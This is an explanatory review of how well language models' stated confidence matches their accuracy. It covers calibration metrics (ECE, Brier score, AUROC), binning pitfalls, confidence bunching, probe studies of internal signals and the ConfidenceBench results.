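# How well language models' stated confidence matches reality, from trivia questions to judgments about fraud

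## What stated confidence is and how its calibration is measured

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. When a user asks an assistant how sure it is of an answer, the number it gives is the model's stated confidence, which many researchers call "verbalized confidence". This number matters most when someone intends to act on it. For example, a company might have an agent (a language model that uses files and tools on its own) read its accounts, and the agent might report that it is 90 percent sure a supplier's invoices are fake.

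The outcome of this one case would not show whether 90 percent was accurate. If the invoices prove genuine, the agent had allowed a 10 percent chance of that, and if they prove fake, 60 or 99 percent would have fitted just as well. An auditor would have to collect every case in which the agent wrote 90 percent and count how many involved fake invoices. If nine in ten did, the agent is calibrated at 90 percent, meaning that its stated probability matches the actual frequency. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives a similar example: of 100 predictions at 0.8 confidence, 80 should be right.

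Calibration depends on which cases are counted. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, define calibration over a population and point out that a score cannot in general be calibrated to several populations at once. An agent whose 90% confidence judgments are right about 90% of the time on a test set where half the suppliers cheat may be badly miscalibrated at a firm where one in a thousand does. The proportion of cases in which a claim is true, here the share of suppliers who cheat, is called the base rate.

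### Stated confidence and token probability

There is another place to look for a model's confidence. A model writes its output token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at each step the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question a researcher can read off the probability of the letter "A" without asking the model anything about its confidence. For an answer that runs to $n$ tokens, the probabilities multiply:

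$$P(\text{whole answer}) = a_1 \times a_2 \times \cdots \times a_n$$

Here $a_k$ is the probability of the $k$-th token, given the question and the tokens already written.

Long answers therefore get small probabilities, and researchers often take the $n$-th root to make answers of different lengths comparable.

The token probability of an answer can change greatly with the text before it, which makes it hard to treat that probability as what the model "really" believes and stated confidence as a report on it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four sets of questions. They fixed each model's answer and measured its token probability after different prompts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally asked the model for its best guess and a probability. Part of this rise is expected, because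 the model had produced the answer under the second prompt, and an answer tends to be more probable in the context that produced it. Even so, judged by token probability, the models looked underconfident in 18 of 20 combinations of model and question set after the bare question, and overconfident in all 20 after the longer prompt. In eight combinations, changing the prompt also changed whether token probability or stated confidence was better calibrated.

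In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) add a third signal, behavior such as hedging or refusing to answer, and ask researchers to state which signal they are testing. They point out that users, and other programs that act on a model's output, see only the text, just as the company with the suspicious invoices sees only the written 90.

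### Sure of an answer, or sure of a claim

When a model states 95 percent, it can mean that its own answer is 95 percent likely to be correct, or that a particular claim is 95 percent likely to be true. For a yes-or-no question, the first number can be converted to the second. If a model answers "no" with 95 percent confidence, it gives the claim a 5 percent probability of being true. Recording that answer as a 95 percent probability of "yes" would reverse the model's judgment.

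In one published study, a model asked for its confidence that the answer was "yes" evidently gave its confidence in its own answer instead. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, asked five leading models 300 questions from Kalshi, a US exchange where people bet on events. The prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer and then a number from 0 to 100 expressing confidence that the answer is "yes". OpenAI's GPT-5.2, run with extended reasoning, gave a number below 50 only once. Taken literally, it favored "yes" on 299 of the 300 questions. But only 40 percent of the questions came out "yes", and the model's answers were right 65 percent of the time, so it must have given high numbers with many of its "no" answers.

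Nel's calibration figures nonetheless treat the models' stated confidence as the probability of "yes". They show the model was 96 percent confident and 34 percent accurate on 104 forecasts, but another table in the paper shows it was wrong on only 28 percent of forecasts above 90 percent confidence. The 34 percent is the share of those 104 questions whose outcome was "yes". The model was still overconfident, since it averaged 80 percent confidence and was right 65 percent of the time, but this gap is much smaller than the one in the paper's headline. The counts for three of the other four models show the same confusion, and only those for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 are roughly consistent with the prompt.

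When a question has four options, a model's confidence in one doesn't reveal its confidence in each of the others, because 70 percent for option B leaves 30 percent to divide among the other three in unknown proportions. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) therefore asked models about each option separately, so each rating applied to a specific claim. Across six open models, percentage ratings averaged 18 points higher when an option appeared as the model's own reply than when the same option appeared in the user's message, and the ratings of the user's version were better calibrated. Kim and Kang found that wording also affects confidence. They supplied correct trivia answers in two accepted spellings, and confidence was 11 points higher for the benchmark's standard form than for a listed alias.

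### Calibration curves and the expected calibration error

For confidence in a model's own answers, the formal definition of perfect calibration is

$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

In words: among all answers with confidence $p$, a share $p$ are right. For claims, replace "answer is right" with "claim is true".

A reliability diagram plots stated confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean overconfidence. The version for claims plots the probability of "true" against how often the claims were true. In that version, an overconfident model's points lie above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) advises readers to double-check the axis labels, which is good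 advice given the Kalshi figures. As Guo and colleagues mention, the diagram does not show how many answers each point represents.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. The researcher sorts the answers into groups ("bins") of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share right in each group, ignores its sign, and averages the gaps with each group weighted by its size:

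$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\,\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ the number overall. Take an invented model that has answered 200 questions.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 20 points |
| 90% | 80 | 56 | 70% | 20 points |
| 80% | 60 | 36 | 60% | 20 points |

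Every group is 20 points too confident, so the ECE is 0.20. Average confidence is 88.5 percent and accuracy is 68.5 percent (137 of 200), so overconfidence, the difference between the two, is also 20 points. The two measures agree here only because every group errs in the same direction. A model that was 20 points overconfident on half its answers and 20 points underconfident on the other half would still have an ECE of 0.20, but its average overconfidence would be zero.

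### How the grouping changes the result

For the same reason, regrouping the 200 answers would not change the gap, which is still 20 points when they are all in one group. Regrouping usually does change the ECE. Suppose a model states 91 percent confidence in 100 answers, of which 99 are right, and 99 percent confidence in another 100, of which 91 are right. If the answers are grouped by stated confidence, the ECE is 0.08. The common ten-bin scheme puts them all in a single bin running from 90 to 100 percent, where average confidence and accuracy are both 95 percent, so the ECE is zero.

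*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proved the general rule that averaging within bins can hide calibration error but never add to it. For one image classifier tested on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, the measured error was about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) reports a similar case, in which an average error of about 2 percent in the top bin hid a large error between 0.90 and 0.96, because most of the answers in the bin had confidence above 0.98 and were well calibrated.

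Very narrow bins have a different problem: each holds only a handful of answers, so chance alone moves the share of correct answers away from the stated confidence. ECE counts deviations in both directions as error, so they don't cancel out. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) finds that the measured ECE can be higher or lower than the true error, and that the best number of bins grows with the sample size.

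The ECE of stated confidence is especially sensitive to binning, because models favor a few round numbers and a small shift in a bin's edge can move hundreds of answers at once. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) scored one set of GPT-5.2's answers to exam questions with different bins. Ten bins gave an ECE of 0.082, fifteen gave 0.095 and twenty gave 0.102, while ten bins with equal numbers of answers in each gave 0.051. The largest figure is twice the smallest for the same answers and confidence. The difference between an ECE of 0.08 in one study and 0.10 in another may therefore come only from binning, although a gap between 0.05 and 0.40 is too wide for binning to explain.

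### The Brier score and the constant forecast

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which counts as 1 if the answer was right (or the claim true) and 0 if not:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Being right at 95 percent costs 0.0025 and being wrong at 95 percent costs 0.9025. To see what the score rewards, suppose a claim has a true chance $q$ and the model states $p$. The expected cost is

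$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first term is zero only when $p = q$, so exaggerating or hedging cannot improve the expected score. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The other term, $q(1-q)$, comes from the uncertainty of the outcome and does not depend on $p$.

A model's Brier score can be compared with that of a forecaster who gives every case the same probability. If that probability is the overall share $\bar{y}$ of right answers or true claims, the forecaster's Brier score is $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$. Some studies report a Brier skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to this baseline. A negative skill score means the model did worse than the baseline.

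In the example of 200 answers, the model's Brier score is about 0.252. A constant confidence of 68.5 percent would score better, at $0.685 \times 0.315$, or about 0.216, which gives the model a skill score of −0.17. The model's stated confidence is still informative, because the answers at 95 percent were right more often than those at 90, and those more often than the ones at 80. The squared error splits into two parts, as Kumar and colleagues note for the general case. Miscalibration contributes $0.20^2 = 0.040$, and the remaining 0.212 is uncertainty within the three groups. Subtracting 20 points from every stated confidence would lower the score to 0.212, slightly better than the constant's. The ranking therefore improves the score by less than 0.004, while the overconfidence worsens it by about ten times as much. The comparison favors the constant, however, because the 68.5 percent is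 known only after the answers have been marked.

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 four-option questions and compared them with a guesser who picks at random and states 25 percent confidence each time, for a Brier score of 0.1875. Five models scored worse than the guesser, but so would a perfectly calibrated model that is right half the time and always states 50 percent, which scores 0.25. When the score is based on a model's confidence in its own answers, a model that is usually wrong can score well by stating low confidence. A fairer baseline is the score a model would get by always stating its own overall accuracy, which is never worse than 0.25. The weakest model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, which is worse than even that baseline.

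### Discrimination

Calibration doesn't measure whether a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that giving every answer a confidence equal to overall accuracy brings the ECE to zero, even though right and wrong answers get the same number. Similarly, an agent that gave every supplier a fraud probability equal to the base rate would be perfectly calibrated, but its estimates wouldn't help anyone choose which suppliers to investigate.

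Discrimination is the ability to tell cases apart, usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as a bet that, when one right answer and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of these bets won, with a tie counting as half a win. A coin flip gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The 200 answers have an AUROC of about 0.57, so their confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones only slightly better than chance, because most of the wrong answers have 90 or 95 percent confidence, levels also given to right answers.

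AUROC depends only on the order of the stated confidences, so adding or subtracting the same amount from all of them leaves it unchanged. This matters to anyone who sets a cutoff, a stated confidence above which a system acts. If the company knows that all the numbers run 20 points high, it can raise its cutoff. If the agent ranks honest suppliers alongside crooked ones, no cutoff will separate them. Kim and Kang recommend reporting a ranking measure beside ECE. In their own results, token probabilities had almost the same average ECE after the bare question as after the longer prompt (0.309 and 0.308), but their average AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757.

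### Known answers, uncertain outcomes and disputed judgments

None of these measures captures why a model might be unsure, and the right amount of confidence depends heavily on the kind of question.

Exam and trivia questions have a known answer, so someone who knows the subject can be certain, and the only uncertainty comes from what the model doesn't know. Many methods for measuring uncertainty assume questions like these. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) finds that existing methods are best suited to well-specified questions with a single answer. When several answers are valid, the measured uncertainty rises even though nothing is wrong, and models often answer just one reading of an ambiguous question with apparent confidence.

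Other questions carry outcome uncertainty, which no one can remove using only the evidence given, however able they are. One example is whether a bill will pass by March, which later events will settle. Another is whether a 50-year-old man with a certain job and education earns more than $50,000, which could be settled by a record not given to the model. Cruz and colleagues built their tests from US census data because people who match on every listed attribute still differ in income, and they differ more when fewer attributes are listed. Outcome uncertainty therefore depends on the evidence given, and another document may reduce it.

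Informed people disagree on some questions that no later event will settle, such as whether a remark is offensive. Researchers often treat the majority view as the correct answer. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, argue that measuring calibration against the majority view is unsound in such cases, which leaves open what "calibration" should mean for these questions.

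A calibrated model can be much more confident on exam questions than on uncertain outcomes, because its average confidence must equal its overall accuracy. Accuracy on exam questions can approach 100 percent, and a model that gets 97 percent right should average about 97 percent confidence. But if the best possible reader of the census descriptions could guess incomes correctly only 75 percent of the time, no model using the same descriptions could do better in the long run, so no calibrated model could average more than 75 percent confidence. It could state 95 percent confidence only for descriptions where 19 in 20 people fall on the same side of the income threshold, and a few attributes seldom predict income that reliably. Uncertainty also raises the lowest expected Brier score, from zero on exam questions to 0.21 on claims that each have a 70 percent chance of being true.

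The fake invoices fall between these categories. Whether the supplier delivered the goods is a fact that somebody at the supplier knows, but the ledger may not reveal it. For an agent with only the ledger, it is an uncertain outcome until a warehouse record or an investigation settles it. Other cases depend on whether a documented but aggressive billing practice counts as fraud, and two competent auditors may disagree about that. Confidence of 90 percent would be modest on an exam question, but it is a strong claim here. To justify it, the agent would need evidence in the accounts of a kind that accompanies real fraud nine times in ten.

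## Trivia and exam questions: confidence bunched between 80 and 100 percent

Stated confidence is easiest to check on questions with known answers, because researchers can mark each answer immediately. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested five models on eight sets of such questions and found that their stated confidence bunched between 80 and 100 percent, a pattern that later studies have repeatedly found. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2, and Vicuna, a smaller open model. The questions covered arithmetic word problems, common sense, dates, counting, professional law and business ethics. The basic prompt asked for an answer and a confidence level, defined as how likely the model thought its answer was to be true.

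Most of the numbers lay between 80 and 100 percent, usually at multiples of five. Accuracy was much lower, and the numbers barely separated right answers from wrong ones. These are the averages over the eight sets:

| Model (2023) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.520 | 0.513 |
| Vicuna | 0.461 | 0.525 |
| Llama 2 | 0.436 | 0.564 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.377 | 0.551 |
| GPT-4 | 0.180 | 0.627 |

These errors are too large to be a product of binning, but they depend heavily on how the prompt asked the models to answer. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, GPT-3.5's ECE fell from 0.66 under the basic prompt to 0.10 when the prompt told it to work step by step, but its AUROC also fell, from 0.65 to about 0.55. The ECE improved because accuracy rose to meet the stated confidence, which did not change. GPT-4 shows this most clearly. With step-by-step working, it got 93.6 percent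 of the problems right and stated 100 percent confidence every time. Its ECE was only 0.064, but its confidence scores could not help identify the wrong answers because they were all the same.

Small models can state even more extreme confidence. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, gave 524 trivia questions to seven open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, usually counted to measure its size). On average, 91.7 percent of the stated confidences were 95 or higher, though the models got only roughly 59 to 76 percent of the questions right. Two of the seven never stated a confidence below 50 in more than 500 answers.

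### The same numbers for easy and hard questions

High confidence would be fine if the questions were easy. A count published in 2024 shows that this isn't the reason for it. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating the Confidence of Large Language Models by Eliciting Fidelity*, asked the chat version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters for a confidence between 0 and 1 on four sets of multiple-choice questions. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, the model gave 0.8 for 955 of 1,221 questions and 0.7 for another 221. The other three sets were ARC-Challenge (school science), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). The published counts are detailed enough to work out the model's average confidence on each set:

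| Questions | Answers at 0.7 or 0.8 | Average confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 96% | 77% | 71% | 0.07 |
| ARC-Challenge | 96% | 77% | 71% | 0.07 |
| MMLU | 97% | 77% | 53% | 0.24 |
| TruthfulQA | 90% | 75% | 43% | 0.31 |

Accuracy fell by 27 points from the easiest set to the hardest, but average confidence fell by only two. The fairly low ECE on CommonsenseQA is therefore mostly luck, since the confidence values the model gave most often happened to be close to its accuracy there. Larger versions of Llama 2 repeated a single confidence value even more often than the smallest did. On CommonsenseQA, the 7-billion-parameter version gave 0.8 for 727 questions, the 13-billion version for 851, and the largest for 955.

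More recent and much stronger models still bunch. Dai and Wang asked six of them for a whole number from 0 to 100 on MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA questions. The most common number and its share of all answers were:

| Model (2026) | Most common confidence | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% |
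| OpenAI's GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% |
| Meta's Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% |
| Meta's Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% |

Each model's three most common confidence ratings made up at least 78 percent of its answers. The study also reports large gaps between stated confidence and accuracy, but these are less trustworthy. GPT-5.2 scored only 78 percent on GSM8K in the study, well below the 93.6 percent reported for GPT-4 on the same benchmark in 2023, which suggests a problem with the prompt or the marking. Such an error would distort the accuracy figures but not how often each model gave each rating.

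### What bunching does to a cutoff

Suppose a system acts on every answer with a stated confidence at or above a cutoff. The invented model from earlier gave 200 answers: 60 at 95 percent, 80 at 90 percent and 60 at 80 percent. Raising the cutoff from 81 to 90 percent changes nothing, because the same 140 answers qualify. Raising it from 90 to 91 percent removes 80 answers, or 40 percent of the total, and increases accuracy among the remaining answers only from 72 to 75 percent.

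Real models behave similarly. In the 2026 study, raising the cutoff from 90 to 91 percent would have removed more than a third of Llama 4 Maverick's answers. For the large Llama 2 model on CommonsenseQA, a cutoff of 0.80 selects 960 of the 1,221 answers, while a cutoff of 0.81 selects five. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 percent confidence in two thirds of its answers, so even a cutoff of 100 percent would keep all of those.

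A model that states only $m$ different confidence levels gives its user only $m$ non-empty selections, wherever the user sets the cutoff. This is a problem when the user has the resources to act on only some of the cases. If a company can investigate only 5 percent of its suppliers and its agent has assigned 95 percent confidence to a third of them, the stated confidence can't pick out the 5 percent. The company has to break the tie with something else, such as the amount of money involved.

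A cutoff can also stop working when the model changes, because models differ in the confidence levels they state most often. A cutoff of 92 that excludes the largest group of one model's answers would include the largest group of another's. A company that replaces its model but keeps its cutoff could get many times more alerts even if the accounts haven't changed.

Asking the same question several times can give finer distinctions in confidence. Xiong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question five times, with step-by-step working, and used the share of matching answers as the confidence. This raised the AUROC from about 0.55 to 0.93 on GSM8K, and from 0.56 to 0.73 across five sets of questions. The gain on professional law was smaller, from 0.52 to 0.66. A model that makes the same mistake all five times still gets a confidence of 100 percent. The method also requires five answers per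 question, and it measures the model's consistency rather than its stated confidence.

### Are the models imitating people?

Xiong and colleagues suggested that the models copy how people express confidence. People also favor multiples of five, and earlier researchers had found similar patterns in the text such models train on.

If models' habit of answering in multiples of five comes from text about percentages, it should persist on a scale where those multiples have no special meaning. Dai and Wang tested this on several unusual scales. In the hardest version, 3 meant no confidence and 38 meant certainty. Only seven of the 36 whole numbers from 3 to 38 are multiples of five, so a model that just converted its confidence to the new scale should choose one about 19 percent of the time. The six models chose one in 58 to 68 percent of their answers. Between 9 and 21 percent of their answers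 fell clearly outside the permitted range. On a scale from 0 to 73, multiples of five made up 71 to 83 percent of answers, compared with 89 to 97 percent on the ordinary scale.

The preference for round numbers weakens on an unusual scale, but much of it remains. This is good evidence that models favor the round numbers themselves, though it is weaker evidence about why, because the study did not count how often each number appears in training text.

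Rounding is also a minor problem. Rounding a confidence to the nearest multiple of five moves it by at most 2.5 points, which, by the formula for the expected Brier score, adds at most $0.025^2$, or about 0.0006. A model could round every number and remain almost perfectly calibrated, provided it used the whole scale. The main problem is that models use two or three numbers near the top of the scale for nearly everything. A preference for multiples of five doesn't explain this, since 35 and 60 are also multiples of five.

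Replacing numbers with words doesn't help much, which also suggests that digits only partly explain the bunching. When Zhang and colleagues had the large Llama 2 model describe its confidence in ordinary language, it chose wording that they scored as 0.9 for 1,172 of the 1,221 CommonsenseQA questions, which is even more bunched than its numbers were. When Cacioli gave the seven small models a list of ten verbal categories, five of them answered fewer than 5 percent of the trivia questions correctly, apparently because the instructions about confidence disrupted the answering.

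On a coarser scale, from 0 to 20, confidence separated right from wrong answers slightly better in every model that Dai and Wang tested, and GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU fell from about 0.08 to 0.05. The change is easy to make, but it doesn't explain why confidence stays high when the answer is wrong.

Imitation could explain why the stated confidences are high as well as why they are round numbers, if people mostly write down their confidence when they are fairly sure. None of these experiments tests that directly. Another possible cause is post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

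### A number loosely tied to the internal signal

Another possibility is that a model contains usable information about whether its answer is right, but its stated confidence reflects little of it. Researchers look for this information in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes at each layer while processing text. They fit a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations with weights chosen to predict something such as whether the answer is correct.

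In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) found that Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, answered 57 percent of 1,000 trivia questions correctly but gave near-maximum confidence to 97.7 percent of its answers. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, compared with 0.805 for a probe on its last layer. This comparison slightly favors the probe, which was trained on 2,000 other questions with the answers already marked, while the model had no such training. However, the spread of the token probabilities at the start of the answer, which requires no training, also did better than the stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.701.

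Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, asked how the signal of accuracy and the signal behind stated confidence are related inside the network. They worked with three families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral) at 7 to 8 billion parameters, and with questions from MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. The experiment had four steps:

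1. One prompt asked only for an answer. The researchers recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and had the model answer each question 50 times to see how often it was right.
2. A separate prompt asked only how confident the model was that it could answer the question correctly. Again they recorded the activations, along with the stated number.
3. They fitted one probe to predict the share of right answers from the first set of activations, and another to predict the stated confidence from the second set.
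4. They compared the two lists of weights, layer by layer.

Both probes worked. In the Qwen base model, whose results the paper shows in most detail, the accuracy probe explained up to 55 percent of the variation on new questions, and the confidence probe up to 85 percent. The comparison in the last step uses the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights, $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

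A cosine of 1 means that the two point in the same direction, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. The cosine stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs to state its confidence accurately, but that the process of writing the statement does not use it.

The cosine alone doesn't fully support that conclusion, because two probes at right angles can still make similar predictions. If two internal quantities always rise and fall together, and one probe uses only the first while the other uses only the second, the probes' weights have a cosine of zero but their predictions agree perfectly. The two probes here also came from different prompts. Another measure in the paper gave different results. For each signal, it subtracts the average activations in low cases from the average in high cases, then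 compares the two resulting directions. When the prompt asked only for confidence, the cosine between these directions reached +0.26, a weak alignment. When the model had to solve the problem and rate its confidence in the same reply, the cosine reached −0.63, so the direction of high confidence pointed partly away from the direction of high accuracy.

That last figure matters because in most tests of stated confidence, including those above, the model gives its answer and the number together. Evidence from models' outputs, rather than their internals, also gives the figure some support. In 2023 Xiong and colleagues put GPT-4's answer into a new conversation and asked how likely it was to be correct. Of the prompts they compared, this one gave GPT-4 the most consistent improvement over the basic prompt. The result fits the finding that models rate an answer lower when it appears in the user's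 message than when it appears as their own.

In the same 2026 study, the researchers read off the accuracy probe's estimate for each MATH question, then added a vector to the model's activations to push its stated confidence toward that estimate. The ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. This strengthens the case for unused information, because the activations held enough of it to make stated confidence much better calibrated. But the correction relies on a probe trained on marked answers, so the test doesn't show that the models could have produced these numbers unaided.

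Evidence from a larger model suggests that stated confidence carries information. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B mainly trivia questions and had it choose a confidence category for each answer. They found information about confidence in the activations at the line break just after the answer, before the model states a category. When they replaced those activations in a high-confidence answer with ones from a low-confidence answer, the stated confidence dropped, although the question and answer had not changed. The activations also predicted stated confidence better than token probabilities alone did. The model used both ends of the scale, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

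Gemma 3 4B, from the same family, scored only 0.554 on trivia. The two studies used different model sizes and prompts, so either could explain the gap. The results are consistent with stated confidence being loosely tied to the internal signal, and most loosely in small models that have to give a percentage along with the answer. No one has shown that the near-orthogonal result holds in the largest models, and Miao and Ungar list this as an open question.

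### ConfidenceBench and the models of 2026

The most detailed recent comparison of commercial models is ConfidenceBench, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues published in July 2026. The first author wrote its 200 four-option questions by hand, and the team keeps them private so that they can't leak into training data. There are 50 in each of four categories:

- **Spatial reasoning**, such as where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over.
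- **High-precision mathematics**, with several steps in which one rounding error leads to a plausible wrong option.
- **Word lookup**, such as the fifth word of a certain chapter of a Harry Potter novel.
- **Unknowable questions**, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

Each of the 15 models answered every question three times and gave a probability from 0 to 100 that its answer was correct. The prompt defined 100 as certain, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess. A human volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and one minute for each. The table shows some of the results. Its last column is the Brier score that the model or person would have received by stating their overall accuracy as their confidence on every question.

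| | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE | Constant at own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76% | 0.07 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.103 | 83% | 0.09 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 | 71% | 0.05 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 | 77% | 0.07 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.145 | 69% | 0.10 | 0.214 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69% | 0.20 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.251 | 58% | 0.17 | 0.244 |
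| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55% | 0.34 | 0.247 |

The top scores are tied, but more of Gemini 3.1 Pro's score comes from accuracy. Its confidence improves on the constant by 28 percent, compared with 43 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 50 percent for the volunteer. Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than the constant, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse.

Claude Opus 4.6, the best model, used the whole range of confidence and was right more often when its confidence was higher. It was somewhat underconfident in all four categories, whereas the usual finding is overconfidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the worst, gave numbers that clustered near 25 and in the familiar range between 80 and 100, and its accuracy hardly rose with its confidence. The prompt probably contributed to the cluster near 25, because it gives that number for a guess.

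On the unknowable questions, the strong models usually stated 25 percent but were right far more often than that. Even Flash-Lite was slightly underconfident here. A stated 25 percent would have been correct if nobody without direct knowledge could beat chance, so the answer options must have contained clues. One person wrote all the options, and the wrong ones may have sounded less likely than the true ones. The volunteer got 28 percent right, which is close to chance for 50 questions. The models' error is mild, because 25 percent correctly marks their answers as guesses and only understates how often they were right.

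GPT-5 scored 0.117 with standard reasoning, 0.121 with high reasoning and 0.141 with low reasoning. These differences are about as large as the variation between runs, so they are weak evidence that more reasoning improves calibration. The larger model of each generation consistently did better than the smaller one, but newer models did not always beat older ones. Flash-Lite, one of Google's latest models in the test, scored worse than both Gemini 2.5 models.

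These scores have several limitations. The claim that two models beat the human rests on one volunteer and a difference of 0.002, which is smaller than the models' variation from run to run. Outsiders can't inspect the private questions. OpenAI's models and the Gemini 2.5 models sometimes refused to quote copyrighted books. The scoring replaced each refusal with a random answer at 25 percent confidence, so a model that refused a hard question avoided the penalty for a confident mistake. Almost 19 percent of GPT-5 Nano's responses were replaced this way.

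The mixture of questions also makes it easier to look well calibrated. The wording alone is enough for a model to separate an answerable sum from an unanswerable question about the color of a kiosk, and giving high confidence to the sum and 25 percent to the kiosk question earns much of the available credit. Separating right answers from wrong ones among questions of the same kind is harder, but a confidence cutoff requires it in practice. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only model in both 2026 studies, stated 100 percent confidence on about two-thirds of ordinary exam questions but tied for the best score on ConfidenceBench. Claude Opus 4.6 was not in the exam study, so its wide spread of confidence may also depend partly on having questions that warrant low confidence.

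The newest models in ConfidenceBench are Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the Gemini 3.1 models, which are all older than the leading models of late 2026. At least on questions whose form shows how hard they are, the better ones are no longer consistently overconfident, as models were in 2023.

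## The same models before and after post-training

The trivia and exam scores can't show whether post-training causes the high confidence, because nearly all the models tested had already been through it. A better test compares the same model before and after post-training. Most of these comparisons use token probability, and they generally show that base models are well calibrated on exam questions and become overconfident after post-training. Stated confidence is a harder case because the mathematics behind base models' good calibration does not apply to it.

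### Why text prediction calibrates token probabilities

A base model learns by predicting the next token in a huge collection of text. Each prediction incurs a penalty, the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that after a certain kind of question the next token is "A" with frequency $q$, and the model gives "A" the probability $p$. The expected loss is

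$$L(p) = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

Setting the slope to zero gives the one value of $p$ at which the loss is lowest:

$$-\frac{q}{p} + \frac{1-q}{1-p} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = q$$

Log loss is therefore a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score. If "A" follows 70 percent of the time, the expected loss (with natural logarithms) is 0.61 for a model that gives "A" a probability of 70 percent and 0.76 for a model that gives it 90 percent.

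The frequency $q$ describes text, so it matches the truth only where the text does. Exam questions suit base models because the answer printed after an exam question is usually right. But a stated confidence such as "90%" is itself text, and log loss only trains the model to predict how often a writer would put "90%" at that point. If the writers were overconfident, a model that predicted them perfectly would be overconfident too.

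Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that calibration requires much less than reaching the lowest possible loss, which real models never do. If a model is 70 percent confident in its most probable answer on each of a group of questions, but only 60 percent of those answers are right, lowering the probability of all of them would reduce its loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind, based only on its confidence in its most probable answer, would help. They then assume that training finds such easy improvements, and support this assumption with partial proofs and experiments. A model can make the adjustment only if it can estimate, before it writes the first token, how likely it is to end up at each answer.

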